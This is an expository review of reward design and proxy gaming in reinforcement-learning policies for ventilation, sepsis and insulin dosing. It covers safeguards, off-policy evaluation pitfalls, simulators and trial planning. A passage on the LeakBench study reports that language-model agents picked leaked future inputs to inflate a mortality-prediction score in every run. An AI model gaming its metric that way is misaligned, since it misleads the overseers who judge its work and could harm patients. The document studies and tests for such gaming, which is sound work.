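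The evidence for leaving survival out is also limited. In off-policy estimates, policies trained on survival alone scored −45.3 for sepsis and −31.1 for ventilation, compared with −12.4 and −19.0 for policies trained on *medR*'s GPT-4 rewards. But the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the separate reward function used for scoring, so the scores do not measure deaths. For kidney support, the scores were almost equal (−35.0 and −34.7), with confidence intervals more than 30 points wide.

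Keeping survival out of training makes it a better check, because nobody has optimized for it. But *medR* applies the check to clinicians' past treatment, which would not include any new way a policy finds to raise the reward.

None of the three choices is clearly best. Survival is the hardest to game but also the hardest to learn from, and physiological measurements are the easiest on both counts. For ventilation, a reasonable compromise would be ventilator-free days, scored as zero for any patient who dies within 28 days, plus physiological rewards too small to outweigh a death.

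### Charging for treatment

*medR* also subtracts a charge for treatment intensity at every step. Leaving out discounting, its policy maximizes

$$\text{health gained}-\lambda\times\text{treatment given}$$

where λ is the price of a unit of treatment. Setting a price works much like setting a limit on total treatment, since the policy will use a stronger dose only if it brings enough extra health. If two treatments have the same effect, it prefers the milder one. The charge is aimed at policies that hide a patient's decline behind ever stronger treatment, like the rising FiO2 behind a steady saturation.

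*medR* reports that policies trained on simpler rewards tended to give higher doses. However, none of its experiments removes only the penalty, so they don't show how much of the difference the penalty explains. Lee and colleagues' simulation gives clearer evidence, because adding penalties for strong settings sharply reduced the use of high oxygen.

The penalty is the same for a patient who needs strong treatment and one who does not. It can also push a policy towards unpenalised treatments. Lee and colleagues penalise high oxygen and large breaths but not PEEP, so a policy that also controlled PEEP could raise that instead. The ART trial suggests that this could harm patients.

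Even a large penalty does not guarantee that a policy will avoid a treatment. When Festor and colleagues penalized unsafe decisions, the AI Clinician recommended only slightly fewer of them. A developer who wants to rule out a treatment entirely has to remove it from the policy's options.

### Keeping to treatments that clinicians have used

The simplest restriction is to allow only treatments that appear in the records. In the version of IntelliLung that divides settings into ranges, Yousuf and colleagues kept only the combinations found in their data, about 7% of those possible. This removes combinations that clinicians avoid, such as a very low tidal volume with very low oxygen, so the program can no longer overestimate their value.

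But a combination stays on the list if any clinician used it for any patient, so high PEEP that was reasonable for someone with severe ARDS remains available for someone with nearly healthy lungs. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may still propose unsafe actions that occur in the records, and they plan to work with clinicians to identify these actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which *medR* uses for sepsis and ventilation, is stricter because it allows only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to choose for a patient in the same state.

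DeepVent's conservative training discourages rare treatments without banning them. Kondrup and colleagues compared DeepVent with an otherwise similar program without this feature. The highest possible return was 1, but the other program's estimates averaged more than that, and were even further off for patients with unusual measurements. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1, including for these patients. The other program often recommended tidal volumes above 15 millilitres per kilogram, while most of DeepVent's recommendations were between 5 and 7.5.

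This is good evidence that conservative training reduces overestimation, but such training prevents gaming only when the gaming requires a treatment that clinicians rarely use. If clinicians often use large breaths to improve a reading, a conservative policy can do the same.

IntelliLung's results show how the estimated return changes as a policy moves away from clinicians' choices. In the table, closeness is the average log-likelihood of the policy's choices under a model of the recorded care, so a higher number means a closer match.

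| Policy | Closeness to recorded care | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| Recorded clinicians | | −8.83 |

Policies that depart further from clinicians' practice appear to do better. This could mean better treatment, but overestimation or gaming would produce the same pattern, since the return is calculated from the proxy reward. Yousuf and colleagues consider HybridIQL the most likely to win clinicians' acceptance because it stays closest to what they do.

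Closeness can also mislead developers who look only at overall patterns, because a policy can choose large and small breaths about as often as clinicians do and still give them to different patients. Clinicians and the policies chose tidal volumes with similar distributions. But once the model took each patient's condition and other settings into account, closeness on tidal volume was −11.77 for HybridIQL and −167.77 for HybridEDAC.

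A restriction can weaken at the bedside if the policy recommends a range and someone has to pick a value within it. Yousuf and colleagues simulated this by converting HybridIQL's choices to ranges and then back to single values. The closeness score fell from −0.38 to −35.99 when they picked the most common value in each range, and to −2,452.91 when they picked a value at random.

### Guidelines as limits

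Medical guidelines can rule out treatments that clinicians use too often. *Guideline-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Ventilation in Critical Care* (den Hengst, Otten et al., 2024) added guideline-based safety limits to an existing ventilation system and changed its reward to balance short-term and long-term outcomes. The limits keep ventilation lung-protective. Off-policy estimates from old records suggested that the policy could also reduce deaths at 90 days.

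Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea, policy restriction, in *Reinforcement Learning for Intensive Care Medicine*. Their policies chose PEEP and FiO2 for patients with covid-19, and the restriction blocked potentially hazardous choices. *medR* cites the study as evidence that small changes in reward weights can change a policy profoundly. This is a good argument for firm limits, because a limit on pressure still holds if the designer chose the weights badly.

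Developers can avoid overvaluing some treatments by applying the limits during training. Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the policy will take the best available action at every later step. If a developer adds a limit only after training, some treatments may be overvalued because their estimates assume later actions that the limit now rules out.

Limits do not help a policy choose among the treatments they allow. In ART, more patients died in the recruitment group even though its tidal volumes and average plateau pressures were within the usual protective limits. Guidelines can also set the wrong target. A policy bound by hospital protocols for tight glucose control would have aimed for a target that NICE-SUGAR later found to increase deaths.

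### Staying close to ordinary care

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy for reward hacking lets a policy depart from ordinary care but charges it for doing so. It compares how often patients are in each combination of condition and treatment under the new policy, μ_π, and under a reference policy, μ_ref. As Liu and colleagues present it, the method maximizes

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$$

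Here J_proxy is the average proxy reward, σ is the proxy reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. Because the penalty divides by μ_ref, it is largest for departures that lead to situations that are rare in ordinary care. It is also larger when the proxy correlates less with the true reward.

The earlier example with three kinds of ventilated hours, where the correlation was 0.47, shows the effect. In ordinary care, saturation was slightly low in 25% of hours and settings were harsh in 5%. The table compares three ways of changing that care.

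| Policy | Proxy reward | Proxy reward after the charge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fixes low saturation with harsh settings | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Fixes low saturation with gentle settings | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Replaces harsh hours with slightly low saturation | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The harsh and gentle ways of correcting low saturation score the same without the penalty. Adding the penalty moves the harsh policy's score below that of ordinary care and the gentle policy's score above it. But the method also rejects the last policy, which would help patients, because that policy lowers the proxy reward.

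The result depends on the correlation r, which the designer cannot calculate without knowing the true reward. If the designer assumed r = 0.9 in this example, the harsh policy would score 0.77 after the penalty, higher than ordinary care.

For problems like the insulin example, where small shortfalls built up over many doses, it is important to compare the states patients reach as well as the individual doses. A penalty on unusual glucose levels would detect the accumulated shortfall, which a penalty on each dose could miss.

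### Preparing for the worst proxy

Liu and colleagues use the same information more cautiously. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, find the one under which the new policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that case. Let z be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. The worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

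$$r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}$$

The first term credits the policy for its proxy gain, and the second subtracts a penalty for changes in care that the gain does not account for. In the example, fixing low saturation with harsh settings has a worst case of −0.50 after conversion to points, which matches the patients' actual outcome. With gentle settings, the worst case is a gain of 0.15, and the actual gain is 0.25.

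The guarantee applies only if the policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches. Elsewhere, the records contain no information about the true reward, so the worst case has no limit.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the insulin task, with treatment cost as the proxy and health risk as the true objective. They estimated the difference between the learned policy and the reference policy with a classifier trained to tell their behavior apart. Laidlaw and colleagues' original method trained this classifier only briefly, so Liu and colleagues also ran a version that trained it more. The scores are relative to the reference policy, and higher is better.

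| Method | True reward (thousands) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for departing from the reference | 6.0 | −27.5 |
| Same charge, better-trained classifier | 6.3 | −8.8 |
| Training for the worst case | 6.3 | −1.7 |

All three policies improved patients' health even though they trained only on cost, whereas the unrestricted policy withheld insulin. The new objective did not improve the true reward beyond what the better classifier achieved, and the classifier accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement in the worst case. Training for the worst case does best on that measure, as expected, because that is what it optimizes.

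Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For insulin, that value was 0.9. This method avoids using the true reward, but it can favor a correlation that is too optimistic, because assuming a higher correlation makes the worst case look better for any policy that raises the proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known measurements. This version suits a proxy that has the wrong weights, but not one that omits something important. In the epidemic simulation, its worst-case score was 0.65 when the possible true rewards used only the proxy's measurements, and −0.17 when they could also include the omitted political cost. A ventilation reward that omits lung injury would have the same problem. They did not run this version on the insulin task, where each reward has only one component.

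Both methods improve a policy by running it repeatedly and observing which situations it reaches. That is easy with simulated patients, but hospital developers would have to estimate from old records which situations a new policy would reach.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with the designer's proxy and add a learned correction, g:

$$R_{\text{repaired}}=R_{\text{proxy}}+g$$

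In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy. Someone then compares pairs of results and says which is better. The method assumes that the probability of preferring result A to result B depends on the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The correction must fit these preferences, but the training is also designed to keep it small. The method pushes the correction towards zero where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy ranks a pair incorrectly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse result rather than raising it for the better one. For example, if the proxy favored a patient with cheap treatment and dangerously high glucose, the correction would mainly remove the reward for that patient's treatment.

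On the insulin task, each round used 1,521 comparisons between stretches of treatment up to 160 hours long. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better health than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and staying close to the reference policy. The reference policy was a rough copy of a few expert demonstrations, which limited how much a policy kept close to it could improve. In repeated runs, the advantage over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round.

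The repaired reward is still a proxy, and patients' health eventually deteriorated when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a new policy on it for much longer than they had during the repair. They recommend training for about as long as during the repair. Their theory guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, provided that the preferences are error-free and every relevant pair is compared. Repair can also stop too early, because once a policy beats the reference and the reward ranks the two correctly, further comparisons may reveal nothing to correct.

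No clinician took part in these experiments. The program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. In a simpler simulation, performance fell when the researchers increased the errors enough to reduce the chance of judging a pair correctly from, for example, 90% to 75%.

Clinicians would also need to see the harm to report it. Insulin is a favorable test because dangerous glucose levels show up in a glucose record, whereas lung injury doesn't show up in a saturation record. A doctor comparing two saturation records might well prefer the one with steadier readings even if that patient's lungs were more damaged, and the comparison would then confirm the faulty proxy. Showing doctors the ventilator pressures and the patient's later course would help, but that requires a simulator that models lung injury.

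### Learning the reward from clinicians' choices

Another approach is to infer the reward from what clinicians do, known as inverse reinforcement learning. A common version assumes that clinicians usually choose good treatments but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

Here Q_R(s,a) is the value of treatment a for a patient in state s if the reward is R, and β measures how consistently clinicians choose the best option. The program searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. The result could reveal considerations that a designer forgot to include, such as clinicians' reluctance to raise PEEP when blood pressure is low.

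But many rewards can explain the same choices. If clinicians raise FiO2 whenever saturation drops, that pattern alone does not show whether they value saturation for itself or as a means to survival. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated garden, where a program learned a reward from scratch using comparisons. Better results always involved visiting more tomato plants, so after 1,800 comparisons the program had learned to reward each visit to a plant instead of each plant watered. Its policy then stayed at one plant. A program that learns a medical reward could likewise reward each hour of good saturation because good care usually includes such hours.

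Developers can also skip the reward and train a program to copy clinicians. Kondrup and colleagues estimated a survival score of 0.572 for such a program, compared with 0.502 for the clinicians it copied. Copying may remove some individual errors, but the gap could also reflect different scoring methods. The clinicians' score comes from their patients' recorded outcomes, while a neural network estimated the program's. This difference in methods could also explain part of DeepVent's advantage over clinicians.

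### When the records already contain the problem

Most of these safeguards use clinicians' past behavior as a standard, but clinicians also aim for proxies. Much recorded ventilation exceeds protective limits, and clinicians chose some of it in response to faulty oximeter readings. A policy restricted to recorded treatments can still do whatever clinicians did often, and a reward learned from their choices may include the same mistaken targets.

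Keeping a policy close to ordinary care can even block an improvement. Suppose a hospital's staff already use harsh settings whenever gentle ones leave saturation low, so that 70% of hours are on target with gentle settings and 30% are on target with harsh ones. A policy that accepted slightly low saturation in that 30% of hours would raise the true reward from 0.10 to 0.70. But slightly low saturation never appears in this hospital's records, so μ_ref is zero there, the penalty is infinite, and the safeguard would keep the harmful habit in place.

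Clinicians differ, and their records contain good care as well as bad. Implicit Q-learning, the method behind HybridIQL, learns from the more successful recorded choices without estimating the value of unrecorded ones. If some doctors use gentle settings and their patients do better, a policy could learn from them while staying within the records. This works only if the reward measures the benefit and the records include the doctors' reasons for choosing differently. If the reward were for saturation alone, the policy would learn from the doctors who were best at raising saturation.

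Developers can also choose a better reference than average care, either by training only on records with protective tidal volumes or by using a written protocol as the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method depends less on the quality of the reference, because it uses the reference for contrast and does not keep the policy close to it. In their simulations, a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well. The method depends more on the quality of clinicians' judgments, and clinicians who prioritize saturation at the bedside may also favor it in comparisons.

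A more modest defense is that these methods are meant to stop a new policy from making care worse. If a hospital already uses harsh settings, a policy that copies them would not injure more patients. This is a fair defense of the safeguards, but it gives the hospital no reason to adopt the policy, since its patients would be no better off.

The best answer to this objection is to use a reference supported by randomized trials, where one exists. ARMA provides strong evidence for smaller breaths, so a developer can justify limiting tidal volume even if most clinicians in the records exceeded the limit. Trials of oxygen targets and PEEP have ruled out some harmful strategies but haven't identified the best setting for each patient, so the objection still applies there, and a policy that stays close to the records may repeat errors that nobody has recognized.

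## Testing for proxy gaming before and during use with patients

Developers usually test a finished policy with an off-policy estimate of its return, typically calculated from the same reward they used in training. A policy that games that reward will therefore pass the test. Even a perfectly accurate estimate cannot show that the proxy is wrong, because the calculation doesn't include the patient's health.

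### A worked estimate

Weighted importance sampling, a common way to make the estimate, gives most weight to recorded patients whose clinicians did what the new policy would have done. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy π would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's weight:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

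Here G_i is the return from patient i's record, and V̂ is the estimated value of the new policy.

Suppose clinicians randomly assigned 100 ventilated patients with slightly low saturation to gentle settings (80 patients) or harsh settings (20 patients). A new policy, trained to bring saturation into range, chooses harsh settings 90% of the time.

| Recorded settings | Patients | Weight of each | Saturation on target | Survived |
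|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 48 | 64 |
| Harsh | 20 | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 19 | 12 |

The weights add up to 100, so the estimated share of patients on target is (0.125 × 48 + 4.5 × 19)/100, or 91.5%, compared with 67% under the clinicians. This estimate is sound, and more records would only make it more precise. The developer sees the problem only by scoring the policy on something other than its reward. Applying the same weights to survival gives 62%, compared with 76% under the clinicians.

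The harm is also harder to establish than the improvement. The 95% confidence interval is about 83–100% for saturation on target and 43–81% for survival, so the proxy clearly improved, but the extra deaths could be due to chance. Designers choose proxies partly because these measures respond strongly to treatment, which is also why testers may need far less data to confirm the gain than to detect the harm.

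The example has only one decision. If a policy picks a single treatment at each decision, a patient counts only if the clinicians made the same choice every time. With 18 decisions and 80% agreement at each, fewer than 2% of patients remain.

### Few patients, and unusual ones

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried several estimators on sepsis records. They used survival as the reward, so the problems they found arise even when the reward is sound.

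Of 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had any weight under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had any weight. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others. Jeter and colleagues later found the same bias when they examined the AI Clinician.

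Estimates from a learned model of the patients varied less but were far too optimistic. They put the learned policy's score at about 70, although a group with no deaths and the usual length of stay would score only about 50.

Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler check that plots deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Deaths were lowest where the two doses agreed, but this is weak evidence for the policy because random doses and no treatment produced similar curves, largely because sicker patients receive larger doses. VentPilot's result, that patients whose care resembled its recommendations had more ventilator-free days, comes from a similar comparison. Repeating that analysis with a deliberately bad policy would help show how strongly the result supports VentPilot.

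Odd recommendations can also have causes other than the reward. When the group let a program decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, the program recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians used it. It had identified patients who needed treatment, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the program could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

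*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which a policy's true performance could be measured. Oberst and Sontag trained the policy on simulated sepsis patients, with the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. Importance sampling and a model-based estimate both overestimated the policy's performance, which was poor when they ran it in the simulator.

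Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in the *Nature Medicine* comment *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, advise readers to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced clinicians' decisions and how many patients the estimate is actually based on. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data. The results varied considerably with the evaluation metric and how they set up the problem, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than learned policies.

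### Choosing among policies

IntelliLung's developers used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second value function to predict the finished policy's return. This function has to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from the records, so its estimate is least trustworthy for HybridEDAC, whose policy scored best but also differed most from recorded care.

For each algorithm, Yousuf and colleagues first kept the 10% of saved versions that stayed closest to the records, then chose the one with the highest estimated return. The first step limits overestimation, but the second selects for a high proxy score, so it would favor a version that games the reward over one that doesn't.

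*medR* scores policies with a separate reward function, which is a better test than scoring each policy by its own reward. But language models wrote both that function and *medR*'s training rewards, so the two may omit the same harms. *medR* also calls weighted importance sampling unbiased, whereas Gottesman and colleagues explain that the weighting adds some bias but reduces variance.

Its other measure is how often a policy agrees with clinicians' treatment of patients who survived. For ventilation, every method agreed with clinicians on all three settings together between 20% and 24% of the time. Some survivors recovered despite harsh settings, so agreement with their care is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

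Different estimators can also disagree about which policy is best. In Lee and colleagues' study, fitted Q-evaluation scored neural networks above decision trees, while importance sampling rated one of those networks particularly poorly. Counting the settings each policy chose was more informative, since it showed that one tree almost always chose high oxygen. Developers can always do this, because they know exactly which settings a policy would choose for each recorded patient, even when they can only estimate the outcome.

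A decision tree also lets clinicians read its rules. One of Lee and colleagues' trees divides patients at carbon dioxide pressures of 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg, far from the levels clinicians normally aim for. A neural network could contain equally strange thresholds without anyone noticing.

### Simulated patients

Chang and Kuo's simulator finds the 100 recorded observations most similar to a simulated patient's and keeps those followed by the same ventilator settings. It then uses what happened next in those cases to generate the patient's next hour. They compared seven algorithms under five versions of the reward. The main version gives 10 points if the patient meets guideline criteria for removing the breathing tube for six hours in a row, and deducts 10 otherwise.

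Policies from all seven algorithms met the criteria in 92–95% of runs with the most severely ill simulated patients, compared with 39% for simulated physicians. This mainly shows that the algorithms can achieve what they are rewarded for. The simulator represents a patient's changing condition only by heart rate, breathing rate and saturation, so it cannot reveal lung damage.

The comparison with physicians is also doubtful. One of the seven algorithms, behavior cloning, only imitates physicians, yet it reached 92%. This is probably because the simulated physicians' settings are drawn at random from the recorded mix, while behavior cloning mostly outputs common ones. If so, most of the apparent advantage comes from consistency rather than reinforcement learning.

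Varying the reward is a more promising way to look for gaming. When Chang and Kuo raised the final reward from 10 to 100, several algorithms met the criteria sooner but less often overall. They also chose more treatments that clinicians had not used in similar patients. A developer who sees such a change should closely examine how the policy earns the larger reward.

Tests in the simulator also showed that an algorithm called soft actor-critic could fail when trained on data from elsewhere. It met the criteria in 94% of severe cases after training on one hospital's records, but in only 7% after training on records from other hospitals. However, the simulator itself had only 368,169 training examples to cover an estimated 50 trillion possible observations.

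A digital twin instead uses equations for the lungs and circulation, with starting values that represent an individual patient. Yu and colleagues tested policies on 98 twins, using a simulator calibrated with data from Aachen University Hospital. They counted how often a policy kept oxygen pressure at 60 mmHg or more, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or less, and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH2O or less.

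| Policy | Estimate from old records | Met all three limits in twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' policy | 0.87 | 48.0% |

The estimate from old records put DeepVent well above the clinicians, but DeepVent did worse than the clinicians in the twins. This is a warning about off-policy evaluation in ventilation, although the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 34 of the 98 twins for DeepVent, 43 for clinicians and 47 for Yu and colleagues' policy, which beat the clinicians by only four simulated patients.

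That policy's reward also favored lower driving pressure, the difference between peak pressure and PEEP, so the pressure limit is not a fully independent check. None of the limits covers FiO2, so a policy that maintained oxygenation by giving 100% oxygen could meet all three.

### Information from the future

A model can also do well in testing because its inputs include information that nobody would have at the bedside. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build models to predict deaths in hospital. The agents chose the models' inputs to maximize a standard accuracy score. The options included length of stay and later procedures, which are unknown when a patient is admitted.

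In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose such inputs in all ten of their runs. They chose none in ten more runs where they were instructed to predict at admission. A simple program that keeps adding whichever input most improves the score also chose such inputs, so the problem does not depend on language models. Bao and colleagues call this reward hacking without attributing intent.

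The usual accuracy score, the area under the ROC curve, barely shows the problem. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and in MIMIC-IV the leaked inputs raised it by only 0.07. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to how well a model picks out the few patients who die, rose by 0.38.

In one experiment, an automatic check traced every input to its source and to the time it became available. It caught the leak in all ten runs, even after the researchers gave the inputs misleading names. A filter that looked for suspicious names caught none of the disguised inputs. However, the check relies on what the agent declares about where an input came from.

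LeakBench does not cover treatment policies, but developers could apply the same check to them. Lee and colleagues filled gaps in their records by copying measurements backward as well as forward, for up to five four-hour steps, so a policy could receive a value that staff did not measure until 20 hours later. Chang and Kuo also copied values backward. A policy at the bedside will not have these later values, though nothing suggests that copying them backward changed either study's conclusions.

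### Running silently beside clinicians

A policy's first test on live patients can be silent, meaning that the policy makes recommendations nobody sees. IntelliLung's study in Germany, Spain and Poland, due to finish at the end of 2027, works this way.

Silent running is useful for finding practical failures, such as missing data, late blood results or patients unlike those in the training records. It is less useful for detecting gaming. IntelliLung's main measure is how much of the time clinicians' settings fall within the recommended ranges, and a policy that had learned clinicians' bad habits would score well on it.

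Silent running also can't show the results of following the policy's advice, because the clinician's settings determine the patient's next state. If the policy would keep raising FiO2 to hold saturation steady while the lungs failed, investigators would see only separate first steps, not the full sequence of increases. They can still record how often the policy recommends more oxygen or pressure than the clinician chose, and for which patients.

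Once clinicians begin to follow the advice, investigators need to track outcomes that the reward leaves out. Some of these can reveal harm sooner than deaths do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in ART, a trial would need about 340 patients per group for air leaks and about 1,080 for deaths at 28 days. But air leaks would not have revealed the harm in ARMA, where they were about equally common in both groups. Low blood pressure, new organ failure and reinsertion of the breathing tube are also worth tracking.

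### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

Developers often rely on clinicians as the last safeguard. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician assessed six sepsis patients, prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written all of the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

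The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion raises the figure to 92%. When an actor playing the nurse argued with them, two junior physicians changed their minds and accepted unsafe advice.

They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 2% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe, only about one in 18 of the ones they stopped would be unsafe. Staff who get so many false alarms may check less carefully.

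The unsafe advice was to give extreme doses, which are much easier to spot than gaming. Advice to raise FiO2 for a patient at 89% saturation looks like ordinary care, and the reading on the monitor soon makes it seem right. In the simulated insulin example, each dose was only slightly too small. The 83% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a policy that games its reward.

Explanations may not help much either. When the advice was unsafe, the physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked (half of them) looked more at the AI system's screen, but not significantly more at its explanations. They also did not return to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong.

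### Trials with patients

Only a randomized trial can show whether patients do better with a policy than without it. *Artificial intelligence for mechanical ventilation* (2021), a systematic review of work up to February 2021, found one randomized trial among 95 studies and rated 85 at high risk of bias. Most of these studies did not involve a learned treatment policy.

Learned policies have been tested on patients in other areas of medicine. Festor and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in *Nature Medicine* that used a learned insulin policy to treat 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell. This shows that such a trial is feasible, but the policy was meant to control glucose, so the result cannot rule out gaming.

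They also cite a kidney-injury alert, which was not a treatment policy, as a system that did well on old data but worsened outcomes in use. This somewhat overstates the result, because its randomized trial found no overall effect on the main outcome, though more patients died with the alert at the two non-teaching hospitals. The alert is still a good reason not to rely on retrospective results. ACTiVE, whose main outcome is ventilator-free days, is a better model for testing a ventilation policy than a trial that measures time on target.

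### What device rules require

Yousuf and colleagues expect that IntelliLung may count as a medical device, and plan to design future trials under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14155, the international standard for device trials. The regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. Class III, the strictest class, includes software that informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm, and closed-loop systems that use their own measurements to decide how to treat patients. Makers normally have to test class III devices in a clinical investigation.

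The regulation requires evidence of clinical benefit, which can mean an outcome that matters to patients or a positive effect on how clinicians manage them. Under the second option, a maker could use a proxy as evidence by arguing that more time on target is better management.

US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software does not analyse signals from monitoring equipment. A neural network that reads a continuous oximeter signal is therefore unlikely to qualify. Makers need the FDA's permission before starting a trial that poses a significant risk to patients. The most common route to market, 510(k) clearance, requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can often do this without a trial of patient outcomes. Neither the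 EU regulation nor the US device law specifically requires a test for reward hacking.

### A test plan for one policy

Suppose a developer has trained a policy that sets FiO2, PEEP and tidal volume every four hours. The policy earns one point whenever SpO2 is 92–96% at the end of a step. All results in this example are invented.

Before looking at any results, the team writes down the harms that the reward omits and the findings that would stop the project. As a control, the team also trains a second policy on the same reward, with no limits on the ventilator settings, and confirms that this policy uses harsh settings to raise saturation. If a later test fails to flag the control policy, the test is too weak to clear the real one.

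The team then checks that every input was available at the time of the decision and runs the policy on 1,000 patients whose records it did not use in training.

| Measure | Clinicians | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated steps on target | 67% | 90% | 73% |
| Steps with FiO2 of 60% or more | 15% | 48% | 14% |
| Average tidal volume (mL/kg) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Patients whose care matched throughout | – | 18 | 43 |

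The first version scores very well on its reward. An estimate of survival from only 18 matching patients would mean very little, but the settings alone are reason enough to stop. The team limits tidal volume, adds a penalty for high oxygen and retrains. The revised version gains much less time on target, but it uses smaller breaths and no more oxygen than the clinicians used.

Next, the team runs the revised policy on digital twins whose equations include lung injury. In half of them, the simulated oximeter reads three percentage points too high. The team compares the policy with a written lung-protective protocol on true arterial saturation, plateau pressure, FiO2 and oxygen supply. The team stops if the policy does clearly worse on any of these, even if it keeps SpO2 on target more often.

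The policy then generates settings for 200 patients, but the treating clinicians don't see these settings. When the policy's settings differ from the clinicians', independent specialists judge which are safer without knowing which came from the policy. In a simulated ward, other physicians receive a mix of advice from the revised policy and the control policy. This tests whether they notice advice that raises saturation but harms the lungs, which is harder to spot than an extreme dose.

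If the policy passes, the team starts a randomized trial comparing it with staff who follow a lung-protective protocol. The main outcome is ventilator-free days, counted as zero for anyone who dies within 28 days. Each patient wears a second oximeter that the policy cannot read. An independent committee reviews air leaks, low blood pressure and deaths during the trial.

If 35% of patients would normally die, the trial needs about 1,470 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Detecting a rise to 37% would take about 9,000 per group. A trial of affordable size could therefore miss a modest rise in mortality, so hospitals that adopt the policy should keep tracking deaths.

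The team also decides in advance how to interpret a mixed result. If time on target rises but ventilator-free days do not, the team reports that the policy improved saturation without a demonstrated benefit to patients, and does not recommend its use on that basis. If the developer retrains the policy on new records, the team repeats the tests on the new version, beginning with the count of settings.
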